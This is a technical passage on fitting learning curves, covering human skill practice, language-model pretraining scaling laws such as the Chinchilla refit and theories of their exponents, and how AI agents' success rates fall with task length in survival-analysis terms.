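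The choice of family also changed the estimates of the other parameters. For one person learning a sequence of key presses, the exponential put the typical time at 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after extensive practice. The power law gave 15.9 and 0.11 seconds. Nobody presses a complex sequence of keys in 0.11 seconds, so that estimate was evidence against the power law in this case.

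### Jumps and changes of strategy

An exponential can be an artefact of averaging as well. Suppose a person solves each problem by calculation in four seconds until, on some trial, they switch permanently to recalling the answer in one second. If each problem has a 5 per cent chance of switching on each trial, the average time over many problems on trial N is 1 + 3·0.95^N seconds. This average follows an exact exponential, although the time for each problem drops in a single step.

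A similar effect occurs in mental arithmetic. The psychologists Reder and Ritter gave people two-digit multiplications and similar problems, many of them repeatedly. Before answering, participants had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and calculating it. They switched between the two strategies an average of two or more times per problem. When the data were averaged over participants, one power law for all trials and separate power laws for retrieval and calculation all had R² values above 0.97, so the fit gave little reason to separate the strategies. For individuals, however, separate curves predicted solution times better than one curve in every one of more than 40 comparisons, drawn from these experiments and a later one of the same kind. The two strategies' rates of improvement did not differ significantly, but retrieval was much faster. Part of the overall improvement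 therefore came from using retrieval more often, and a single exponent combined this with the improvement within each strategy.

Staszewski trained a person known as G.G. in mental multiplication for more than 600 sessions, and after the 500th taught G.G. a new method that applied only to problems with a two-digit multiplier. Using separate curves for the periods before and after the change improved the fit in all eight conditions with two-digit multipliers, but in only four of the ten with one-digit multipliers. The gains were small, but they appeared mainly where the new method should have produced them. This is better evidence for a strategy than a bend in the curve alone.

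Even the best available formula can miss such changes. Evans and colleagues tried theirs, the delayed exponential, on data from Rickard, whose participants checked statements of alphabet arithmetic such as "F + 9 = O", which means that O is nine letters after F. In 71 per cent of the practice series, response times dropped sharply instead of gradually. The delayed exponential fit much better than the other formulas but was still inadequate, because in about half of all series people occasionally went back to the slow method after the drop. The formula treated these slow answers as noise, so it overestimated both the variability and the later response times. Evans and colleagues found this failure only by checking the fit point by point.

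Slumps may also come from outside the learner. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed long-term practice on a simple assembly task and found that the power law was only a first approximation. It traces one slump to a mismatch between the person's skill level and their working environment, a cause that no parameter of the curve represents.

### Forecasts and what remains of chunking

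Averages are still useful for some questions. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* accepts them when the question is about the average itself, such as whether a training programme raises reading performance, but objects that "averages don't have psychological processes." A manager who wants to predict how many errors a class of trainees will make next month may need only the class's average curve, even if no trainee follows it. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, treat the choice between individual and averaged fits as a trade-off, since individual fits also have risks. One person's data are noisy and may not be enough to estimate many parameters.

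A forecast from an average depends on the mix of people staying the same. In the earlier example, suppose the school turns away the slowest-learning 16 per cent of applicants. The average error at t = 100 then falls from 0.10 to about 0.005, although no one learns any faster. The forecast also depends on the formula suiting the task. Roessingh and Hilburn (2000) report in *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications* that their own learning-curve data gave different findings from Newell and Rosenbloom's.

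Researchers still fit power laws to group data when they study mechanisms. *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* fits them to the median times of young adults with and without learning disorders, and reports exponents of 0.85 and 0.78. In Logan's theory, "instance acquisition" means storing memories. The exponents are too similar to give much support to the claim that one group stores memories less well, so the argument must depend on other evidence, such as the study's comparison with patterns that the participants had not practised.

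Evans and colleagues conclude that theories that require a power law, including Logan's, need re-evaluation. The chunking theory is harder to judge by the curve, because its simulated power law depended on how often patterns of lights recurred and on a storage probability that Rosenbloom and Newell picked to slow the model down. Changing those assumptions could probably produce a curve closer to an exponential. The survey of individual learners therefore removes the main reason for reading the exponent as a sign of chunking, but it doesn't rule out chunking.

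An experimenter could test whether people store chunks by training them on some arrangements of Seibel's lights and then showing them new ones. People who store chunks should respond faster to new arrangements made of groups they have practised than to new arrangements that combine equally familiar single lights in unfamiliar groups.

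## Pretraining scaling laws and what sets their exponents

It should be easier to find out what an exponent describes from the learning curves of large language models than from those of people. Developers can choose all the text a model learns from, count what is in it, and train a fresh copy on different text, whereas psychologists can rarely control what people have practised before they come to the laboratory.

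In pretraining, the first stage of training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers measure its errors by the loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted the final losses with

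L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of weights in the network, the values that training adjusts, which most papers also call parameters. D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, though it may not equal the unpredictability of language itself. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If β is 0.37, for example, doubling the text cuts the third term by about 22 per cent.

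Developers use the law to divide a computing budget between network size N and amount of training text D. Training takes roughly 6·N·D operations, so for a fixed budget the loss is lowest where α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β). The best N grows as the budget raised to the power β/(α + β). If the two exponents are equal, this power is one half, and N and D should grow at the same rate.

### The Chinchilla refit

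Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio they used to train a 70-billion-weight model called Chinchilla, from which the law takes its name. The third, fitting the formula above, gave about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explained the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure, excluded five with unusually high losses, and refitted the formula.

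| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |
| The same with the five other runs | 1.89 | 463 | 0.345 | 12,530 | 0.452 |

The refit to 240 runs gives about 20 tokens per weight, in line with the other two methods. The original fit went wrong because the code averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the optimiser stop too early. Rounding made it worse, because the paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the third term by 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

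The early stopping also made the error bars too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for β/(α + β), but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. The estimates from resampled data sets agreed because the optimiser had barely moved from its starting values in each refit.

An earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as the compute budget to the power 0.73. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the gap between 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.50 to Kaplan's group leaving the embedding weights (the table that turns tokens into vectors) out of N and working with small networks. The 0.73 exponent therefore partly reflects how the researchers counted parameters, not just how networks learn.

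### Near-equal fits and sloppy models

For a network with a billion weights, the last two rows of the table predict similar losses, even though the sixfold difference in B makes them look like descriptions of different learners. Both predict a loss of 2.63 with ten billion tokens, and they predict 2.37 and 2.39 with 100 billion.

B varies so much because it is the value of the third term at D = 1, when a network is trained on a single token. The smallest training sets had about five billion tokens, so estimating B means extrapolating the curve across almost ten orders of magnitude, and a slight difference in β changes B enormously. The third term is much steadier at ten billion tokens, where it is 0.46 and 0.38, and a higher E makes up nearly all of the remaining difference.

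Physicists call a model sloppy when the data constrain some combinations of its parameters tightly and others only loosely. These combinations are the eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives of the fitting error, taken at the best fit. Each eigenvalue measures how sharply the error rises as the corresponding combination changes. In a sloppy model the eigenvalues differ by many powers of ten, so the good fits form a long, thin region in parameter space. The five parameters of the Chinchilla law are structurally identifiable, since perfect data over an unlimited range would determine each of them, but their practical identifiability, meaning how well real data determine them, can be poor.

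This looseness matters because fits that are almost equally good can give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found two fits to a synthetic set of training runs, both with errors within 1 per cent of the best possible. At 300 times the range of the runs, the two fits differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. A tolerance of 1 per cent is strict. In an ordinary least-squares fit to 50 points, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for one parameter admits fits up to 8 per cent worse than the best.

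To find the best possible fit, Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrote the law so that its predictions on the training runs never fall when any parameter rises. The lowest and highest predictions in any box of parameter values are then at its two extreme corners. Their program repeatedly splits boxes and discards those that cannot contain a good fit. The standard method runs local searches from a grid of points and keeps the best result, but doesn't guarantee how close that result is to the best possible fit.

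They also examined four real sets of runs from the literature, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. Among fits at least as good as the one the standard method returned, the predicted compute needed for a given loss varied 14-fold in one set and up to 146-fold in another. The standard fits had errors 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum, so part of this spread comes from poor optimisation, and the ranges are not directly comparable with the synthetic result. The true ranges could also be wider, because the program found the extreme fits by local search.

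The original Chinchilla advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data has held up better than the individual fitted parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and concluded that the advice was robust. This would be expected if the division depends mostly on a combination of the parameters that the data determine well. Even so, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight for budgets of 10^26 operations or more.

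### How the choice of formula changes the exponents

All these fits assume that the two shortages simply add up. If so, the benefit of more weights doesn't depend on how much text there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this by estimating the slopes of the loss directly from training runs, without choosing a formula first. They found that the benefit of more weights does depend on the amount of text, and that increasing both usually lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. They therefore added one exponent, k:

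L = (A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β))^k + E

On their own 134 runs, the additive law had an R² of 0.992 and the new one 0.998. On the largest runs, which they had held out, the typical error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. The fitted α rose from 0.34 to 0.73 and β from 0.31 to 0.63, while E fell from 1.75 to 1.14 and k was 0.31. In the new formula, the loss of a network with unlimited text approaches its floor as N^(−αk), so the exponent to compare with the old α of 0.34 is αk, which is about 0.23. The corresponding exponent for text is about 0.20, compared with 0.31 in the additive law.

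On another collection of runs, Farseer, the floor E fell from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. A lower k makes the curve flatten more slowly, which can have the same effect on the fit as a higher floor, and none of the runs was large enough to distinguish the two. E therefore can't be used to measure how unpredictable language is, at least from these fits.

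Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, add many more parameters. Their formula can bend several times and includes terms for overfitting and for settings such as the learning rate. They report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than simpler formulas. This is a good reason to use it for forecasting, but its success can be explained by treating its many constants as only a summary of the curves.

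Matching a fitted exponent to two decimal places therefore shouldn't count as support for a theory when a better-fitting formula changes that exponent by a third.

### Rare situations

Novikov's account starts from the learner described in the first section, which masters a situation the first time it meets it. Suppose situation k comes up with probability p_k. The chance that it has not come up in D examples is (1 − p_k)^D, so the chance that the next example is still unfamiliar is

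x(D) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D ≈ Σ p_k·e^(−p_k·D)

With K equally common situations, the share of new examples that are unfamiliar after D training examples is e^(−D/K), the exponential from the first section. If K is 100, 37 per cent of new examples are still unfamiliar after 100 training examples, and about 0.005 per cent after 1,000.

Now let the frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to a power of k. Write p_k = ζ·k^(−(1+b)), where b is positive and ζ makes the probabilities add up to 1. After D examples the learner has probably met the situations for which p_k·D is above 1, which means those up to about k* = (ζD)^(1/(1+b)). The rarer ones beyond k* have a total probability of roughly ζ·k*^(−b)/b. Substituting for k* gives

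x(D) ∝ D^(−b/(1+b))

The exact calculation replaces the sum with an integral over k and substitutes u = ζ·D·k^(−(1+b)). It gives the same exponent and also the prefactor ζ^(1/(1+b))·Γ(b/(1+b))/(1 + b).

If b = 1, the most common situation has a probability of 0.61, the second 0.15 and the third 0.07. The exponent is 1/2 and the constant is 0.69, so the unfamiliar share is 0.69/√D, or 6.9 per cent after 100 examples and 0.69 per cent after 10,000. The learner is the same as before, and only the frequencies have changed. To match the refitted Chinchilla value of β, 0.366, b would have to be about 0.58.

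The formula predates Novikov's paper. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) credits it to Hutter, who derived it in 2021 for a similar toy model. Novikov's model leaves out a great deal about language models, including generalisation, which is most of what people want from a network. Novikov acknowledges that situations in the model are either mastered or not, and that mastering one does not help with another.

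### Skills, dimensions and spectra

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) replaces situations with skills, which it calls quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns quanta in order of how often they are useful. The frequencies come from the data, while the division into discrete skills and the order of learning come from the network.

The same frequencies also give an exponent for network size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that if every quantum takes up the same number of weights, the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to N. The total frequency of the quanta left out then falls as N^(−b). So α should equal b, and β should equal α/(1 + α).

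Checking this relation against the fits above gives mixed results. In the refitted Chinchilla law, α is 0.348, which implies a β of 0.26, well below the fitted 0.37. On the runs by Videau and colleagues, the additive law also fails (0.25 implied, 0.31 fitted), but the law with k does well (0.18 implied, 0.20 fitted). On the Farseer runs, the additive law comes closer (0.21 implied, 0.24 fitted) than the law with k (0.12 implied, 0.16 fitted). The results depend too much on the choice of formula and data set for this to be a fair test of the theory.

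A more direct test is to find the quanta and count how often each is used. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* tried this by grouping pieces of text that would push a trained network's weights in similar directions. The fitted size exponent of 0.083 implied that group sizes should fall with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the groups are compatible with any b from about 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes 0.083 but also exponents five times as large.

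Sharma and Kaplan proposed an account that derives the exponent from the dimension of the data, without assuming skills. Real data usually vary in far fewer ways than their format allows, so they lie near a surface of some lower dimension d. A network with N weights can divide that surface into about N patches, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If it fits a flat piece to each patch, its error there shrinks as the square of the width. A loss that grows as the square of the error then falls as N^(−4/d), so α is about 4/d. An α of 0.348 would mean a dimension of 11 or 12. In this account, the data's dimension sets the exponent, provided the network can fit smooth pieces wherever the data lie.

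To distinguish this account from the quanta account, a researcher can estimate d from the distances between neighbouring data points and check whether α follows 4/d when d changes but the frequencies don't. Sharma and Kaplan measured dimension and exponent separately, most cleanly in artificial tasks where they could vary the dimension. For ordinary text, both accounts may hold. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* models data as clusters of very unequal sizes. Depending on the settings, the limit on performance is either the number of clusters the network has learned or how well it approximates the surface within them. The model also suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, which would make them hard to find as separate steps in training.

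Spectral accounts start from the training process. Near its lowest point, the loss surface is approximately a bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Gradient descent reduces the error along each direction exponentially, at a rate proportional to the curvature. The total error is therefore a sum of exponentials with many different rates, which can follow a power law for the same reason that an average over people can. Novikov shows that the exponent is again b/(1+b) if the i-th largest curvature is proportional to i^(−(1+b)) and each direction's share of the initial error is proportional to its curvature. This exponent describes how the error falls with the number of training steps, not with the amount of data.

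The curvatures depend on both the data and the network, because which inputs count as similar depends on the architecture. One can calculate them without the learning curve, then use them to predict it. This works for kernel methods, which compare examples using a fixed measure of similarity. It is of limited use for language models, which develop new features during training and so change the curvatures. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the exponent can depend on whether a network is learning features and on how researchers preprocessed the data.

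### Predicting the exponent from text

The best evidence that data can set an exponent comes from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). They predicted the exponent for the amount of text from two properties of the text, without fitting any parameters to the learning curve.

The first property is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. Suppose it falls as n^(−c). In a sample of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about D^(−1/2), so a network can detect real ones only up to the distance n* = D^(1/(2c)), where n^(−c) equals D^(−1/2). The second property is how much prediction improves with more preceding text. Suppose the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the last n tokens exceeds its eventual minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−g). A network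 that makes good use of everything within n* then has an excess loss proportional to (n*)^(−g), which falls as D^(−g/(2c)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, g was 0.325 and c was 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, g was 0.265 and c was 0.94, which gives 0.141. With the TinyStories values, ten times as much text lets a network use context 3.7 times as long and removes about 35 per cent of the excess loss. The measured learning curves agreed with both predictions. The curves for individual context lengths also approximately overlapped after rescaling by c and g, which is a stricter test than matching a single slope.

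The phrase "no free parameter" needs some qualification. Cagnetta and colleagues got c by counting tokens, but nobody can count how often every long context occurs, so they estimated g from the losses of trained networks. If g depended on the network, the argument would be partly circular. They got consistent values from several transformer designs, from Mamba (which is not a transformer) and from a method based on counting matches in the text, so g is probably a property of the text.

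The derivation still assumes that the network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the remaining error fell faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks. The tests were small by current standards, with a usable context of a few tens of tokens.

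### Exponents that come from the network

In some theories, the data has much less influence on the exponent. Language models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving different features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied its effect in a toy model. When superposition was weak, the network represented only the most frequent features, and the loss depended on the features' frequencies, much as it does with quanta. When superposition was strong, the network represented all the features, and errors came from the overlaps between them.

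The average squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so doubling a network's width from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halves it from 0.001 to 0.0005. The loss then falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, so the exponent reflects the geometry of the network. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of weights, N, grows as the cube of the width. A loss proportional to 1/m is then proportional to N^(−1/3), and the exponent of 1/3 is close to Chinchilla's α.

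Liu and colleagues tested this account by looking inside four families of open models, which showed strong superposition and matched the toy model's predictions. This is better support than a fitted curve could give, but it is still a correlation. In the toy model, the researchers could vary superposition through weight decay, a penalty on large weights, while keeping the features the same. The equivalent experiment for language models would be to reduce superposition, train on the same text at several widths, and see whether the exponent begins to follow the feature frequencies.

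*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) extends this idea into a general hypothesis that a few generic features determine the exponents, while the details of data and architecture change only the coefficients. One such feature is softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Under this hypothesis, the loss of an incompletely trained network falls with an exponent of 1/3 because softmax approaches very confident predictions slowly.

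The different exponents for stories and Wikipedia articles conflict with this less sharply than they seem to. The 1/3 applies to incomplete training, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues studied networks limited only by their data. Their two predicted exponents, 0.185 and 0.141, have standard errors of 0.013 and 0.025, so the difference between them is only about one and a half times its own standard error. Two texts with more widely separated values of g/(2c) would give a better test.

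Other researchers have kept the data the same and changed the network. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) surveys such comparisons. In one, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained networks to predict the forces on atoms. Some of the networks were equivariant, meaning that rotating the atoms automatically rotates the predicted forces, and others had to learn this relationship. The exponents for weights, data and compute all differed, and because the data and task were the same, those differences must come from the networks. In machine translation, by contrast, the exponent for data was mostly stable when researchers changed the architecture, filtered the data or added random noise.

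A comparison of optimisers in the same survey ran into the problem of sloppy models. Separate fits for each optimiser were too unstable to use, and making all the optimisers share one exponent gave better forecasts. But the shared exponent was an assumption of the fit, so it can't be evidence that the optimisers have the same exponent.

*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) comes closest to supporting the view that fitted exponents describe a network's internal computation. It fitted a four-parameter formula to the performance of recurrent networks whose units vary in complexity, then measured two of the exponents separately inside the networks. The fitted and measured values roughly agreed. One fitted exponent was slightly too high and the other slightly too low, which would be expected if raising one in the fit can compensate for lowering the other.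 Weakening the units' ability to integrate their inputs lowered the first exponent, and reducing the connections between units raised the second, both as the fit had predicted.

### What the indistinguishable curves prove

Novikov argues against inferring structure from a learning curve, based on three mechanisms: a mixture of learners, a spectrum of curvatures and a heavy tail of rare situations. The argument is sound about the curve alone. More precision wouldn't help if the formulas are identical, and the near-equal fits show that real data can't even separate formulas that differ.

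But the argument applies equally to the environment. If a spectrum that depends partly on the network can produce the same curve as Zipf frequencies, then the curve doesn't reveal the frequencies either. So Novikov's stronger claim, that the curve's shape mainly reflects the environment, doesn't follow from the argument.

One of Novikov's own models is a counterexample. In it, all situations are equally common, but the learner becomes less likely to master a new one as the unmastered share x shrinks. If that likelihood is proportional to x^a, then dx/dt = −ηx^(1+a), where η is a constant, and the solution is x = (1 + aηt)^(−1/a). With a = 2, the curve approaches a power law with exponent 1/2 that comes entirely from the learner. The simple learner facing Zipf frequencies with b = 1 also approaches a power law with exponent 1/2, but in that case it comes entirely from the environment.

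An experimenter could easily tell these two learners apart by giving both situations that occur equally often. The simple learner's curve would then become exponential, while the other's would remain a power law. Measuring the frequencies beforehand would also help, because b and ζ fix both the height and the slope of the simple learner's curve. Novikov's conclusion allows for such additional information, and the paper ends by recommending controlled experiments on artificial learners whose structure is known.

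The experiment is harder with language models, because nobody has a list of the situations or skills whose frequencies would need to be equalised, but researchers can do it with artificial data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Barkeshli and others in which networks trained on random walks over graphs showed power-law improvement even though the data had no explicit power-law structure. So although heavy-tailed frequencies are enough to produce a power law in a simple learner, a neural network can show one without them.

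## The half-life of AI agents

Evaluators of AI agents often plot success against task length. This plot is not a learning curve, because task length doesn't measure experience. Researchers have nevertheless interpreted its fitted parameters similarly, as facts about how an agent's work goes wrong. In this case, a proof shows that the curve could not support that interpretation even with unlimited data.

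METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, made this kind of curve well known. It gives agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures the length of each task by the time a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length at which the fitted curve gives it an even chance of success. Public models are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and their abilities are becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. (Agents usually finish much faster than people do, so a horizon is not the length of time for which an agent works.)

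The curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S is the probability of success at a task that takes a human t minutes, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. On a logarithmic time axis this is an ordinary logistic curve. As a function of t itself, its name is log-logistic. It is also the *EdgeBench* formula turned upside down. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by 2^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling on the scale of log odds, so the odds of failure grow about 1.8-fold and β is about 0.87.

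### A constant rate of failure

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Its central quantity is the hazard, which is the rate of failure among cases that have not failed yet. For an agent, the hazard is the chance that the next minute's worth of work ruins a task that has gone well so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this chance stays the same throughout a task. With a constant hazard λ, the probability of success is

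S(t) = e^(−λt)

and every agent has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, equal to ln 2/λ. An agent with a half-life of one hour has a hazard of about 1.2 per cent per minute, and it succeeds at 25 per cent of two-hour tasks and 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. The minutes are the ones a human would need, not the agent's own running time.

Ord's curve has one parameter instead of the two in METR's, and it seemed to fit about as well, though Ord made no formal comparison. Ord's curve implies that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise.

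We would expect a constant hazard if a task were a long chain of subtasks and failing any of them failed the whole task. Ord therefore tentatively took the fit as indirect evidence for such a chain, and as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from their own mistakes.

People's success fell more slowly with task length. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 6 per cent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 per cent. Perhaps people are better at correcting errors. Ord also noted that the human curve averages over people of different ability, which could slow the decline by itself. He added in a footnote that the decline for agents could be slowed in the same way if some tasks are harder per minute than others.

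### Evidence for a falling hazard

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the usual next step after the exponential:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. If κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. The hazard falls with time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. With κ = 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by 24 per cent each time t doubles.

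Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. The human value fits the earlier puzzle well, since a Weibull curve with that shape and a horizon of an hour and a half gives 22 per cent success at 12 hours. Hamilton suggested that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while models keep making random errors throughout. More capable models had a lower hazard overall but not a lower κ, so they did not seem to have become more like people in this respect.

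These results persuaded Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that hazards "systematically decline as the task goes on". Ord gave little weight to the Weibull curve's better fit alone, because a Weibull curve must fit at least as well as the exponential it contains. He gave more weight to the finding that κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

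Ord and Hamilton were both cautious about the choice of formula. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven of 14 language models, and METR's log-logistic curve for the other seven. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Hamilton estimated that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart at very high success rates. A large enough benchmark could in principle solve this common problem of near-equal fits, but more tasks would not fix the separate flaw in inferring a falling hazard from κ.

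### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Each of METR's tasks has one length, so the left and right ends of the curve come from different sets of tasks, and the curve doesn't follow any single task over time. If the long tasks that an agent completes are mostly easy for their length, the hazard calculated from the curve will fall, whatever happens within each task. The same effect makes a group of exponential learners appear to slow down.

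Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly how much this leaves open. In Zhao's model every task has an unobserved difficulty Z that multiplies its hazard. (Survival analysts call such a multiplier a frailty.) The probability that the agent completes a task of length t and difficulty Z is

p = exp(−Z·(t/s)^k)

where k is the shape of the hazard within a task. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1 and rises if k is above 1. Z can have any distribution, provided that the distribution is the same for short and long tasks. METR's curve is then the average of p over all tasks of length t.

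Zhao proved that a log-logistic curve with slope β can arise if and only if k is at least β. With u = (t/s)^k, the curve becomes 1/(1 + c·u^(β/k)), where c is a constant, and it must equal the average of e^(−Zu) over the tasks. The slope of that average at u = 0 is minus the mean of Z. If k is smaller than β, the exponent β/k is above 1, so the curve starts out flat and the mean of Z is zero. Since Z is never negative, every task would then have zero difficulty and the agent would never fail, which contradicts the falling curve. If k is at least β, a known distribution of Z produces the curve exactly. When k and β are both 1, that distribution is exponential, and the curve is the power law that Murre and Chessa derived for learners, with an exponent of 1.

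Averaging can therefore make a rising hazard look constant or falling, but it cannot make a falling hazard look like a rising one. In an extreme case, each kind of problem has its own limit, and the agent always succeeds below the limit and always fails above it. Its failures are not random, and the hazard within a task jumps from zero to certainty at the limit. If the limits vary enough between problems, the average is still a smooth curve with a falling hazard.

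For the typical slope of 0.87, the hazard within a task could thus be falling slightly, constant or rising steeply. Similarly, for Weibull curves, a fitted κ of 0.6 means only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and unequal difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.532. Hamilton's κ may therefore reflect how much the tasks vary in difficulty more than how agents fail. The comparison with people has the same problem, because the human data mix people as well as tasks.

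Within this model, only a slope β above 1 would settle the direction, because it forces k above 1 as well. β exceeds 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio so close to a quarter that rounding to whole minutes could put it on either side.

### Running the same task twice

A second run of the same task supplies what the curve lacks, because both runs share the same Z. If the runs are otherwise independent, the probability that both succeed is p², or exp(−2Z·(t/s)^k). This equals the probability that a single run succeeds at a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaged over tasks, the curve for double success is therefore METR's curve shifted to the left by an amount that depends only on k. At the 50% horizon its height is 1/(1 + 2^(β/k)). With β = 0.8, this gives:

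| Shape k | Hazard within a task | One run succeeds | Both runs succeed | Second succeeds if the first did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | constant | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 2 | rises | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

When k is large, the hazard within each task is steep, and the average can fall this gently only if the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. An agent's result then depends mostly on which task it got and little on luck, so two runs on the same task agree more often. If the agent always solved half the tasks of this length and never solved the others, both runs would succeed half the time.

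METR already has data of this kind, since it ran each model about eight times on each task (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). If six of eight runs succeed, both runs succeed in 30 of the 56 ordered pairs, so the estimate of p² for that task is 0.54. (Squaring 6/8 would give 0.56, which is slightly too high on average.) Zhao cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, in which Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, against about 60 per cent predicted under independence. So the tasks differ in difficulty in ways that their length doesn't capture.

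The method depends on the runs sharing nothing except the task. If a server fault spoils several runs launched together, their results will match for a reason unrelated to the task's difficulty, and the estimate of k will be too high.

### The first steps of a longer task

Repeated runs identify k in the formula, but k still comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. Reading it as a hazard that changes during a task requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are exactly as hard as they would be if they were the whole task.

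Suppose an agent completes a 24-step task in 90 per cent of runs and a 48-step extension of it in 50 per cent. It may still get through the first 24 steps of the longer task 90 per cent of the time and fail mostly in the second half, in which case the hazard rises. Or the longer task may confuse it from the start, so that it gets through the first 24 steps only 60 per cent of the time but rarely fails afterwards, and the hazard falls. The completion rates are 90 and 50 per cent in both cases, so they can't show which one occurred.

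Zhao shows that this problem is general. If an agent's success on each problem declines with length, we can draw a single declining curve through its success rates and imagine an agent for which every short task is the start of the longer one. This imaginary agent produces the same end-of-task results as the real one over any number of runs, so no statistic computed from those results can distinguish them.

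End-of-task data can refute the assumption only in special cases. The obvious one is a longer task with a higher success rate. Another requires repeated runs of the same problems. Suppose an agent always solves half of the 24-step problems and never solves the others, but has an even chance on every 48-step problem. Its average success rate is 50 per cent at both lengths, but its chance of solving a problem in both of two runs falls from 50 to 25 per cent. This can't happen if lengthening a problem never raises its chance of success, because the average could then stay the same only if every problem's chance did. If longer tasks make their early steps harder, however, success usually just falls faster with length, which doesn't reveal that the assumption is false.

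If the hazard is constant during every run, but each step's hazard grows with the square root of the whole task's length, fitting the end-of-task results gives a shape parameter k of 1.5 instead of 1. An analyst would wrongly conclude that agents deteriorate as they work, when every step of a longer task, including the first, is harder than the steps of a shorter one.
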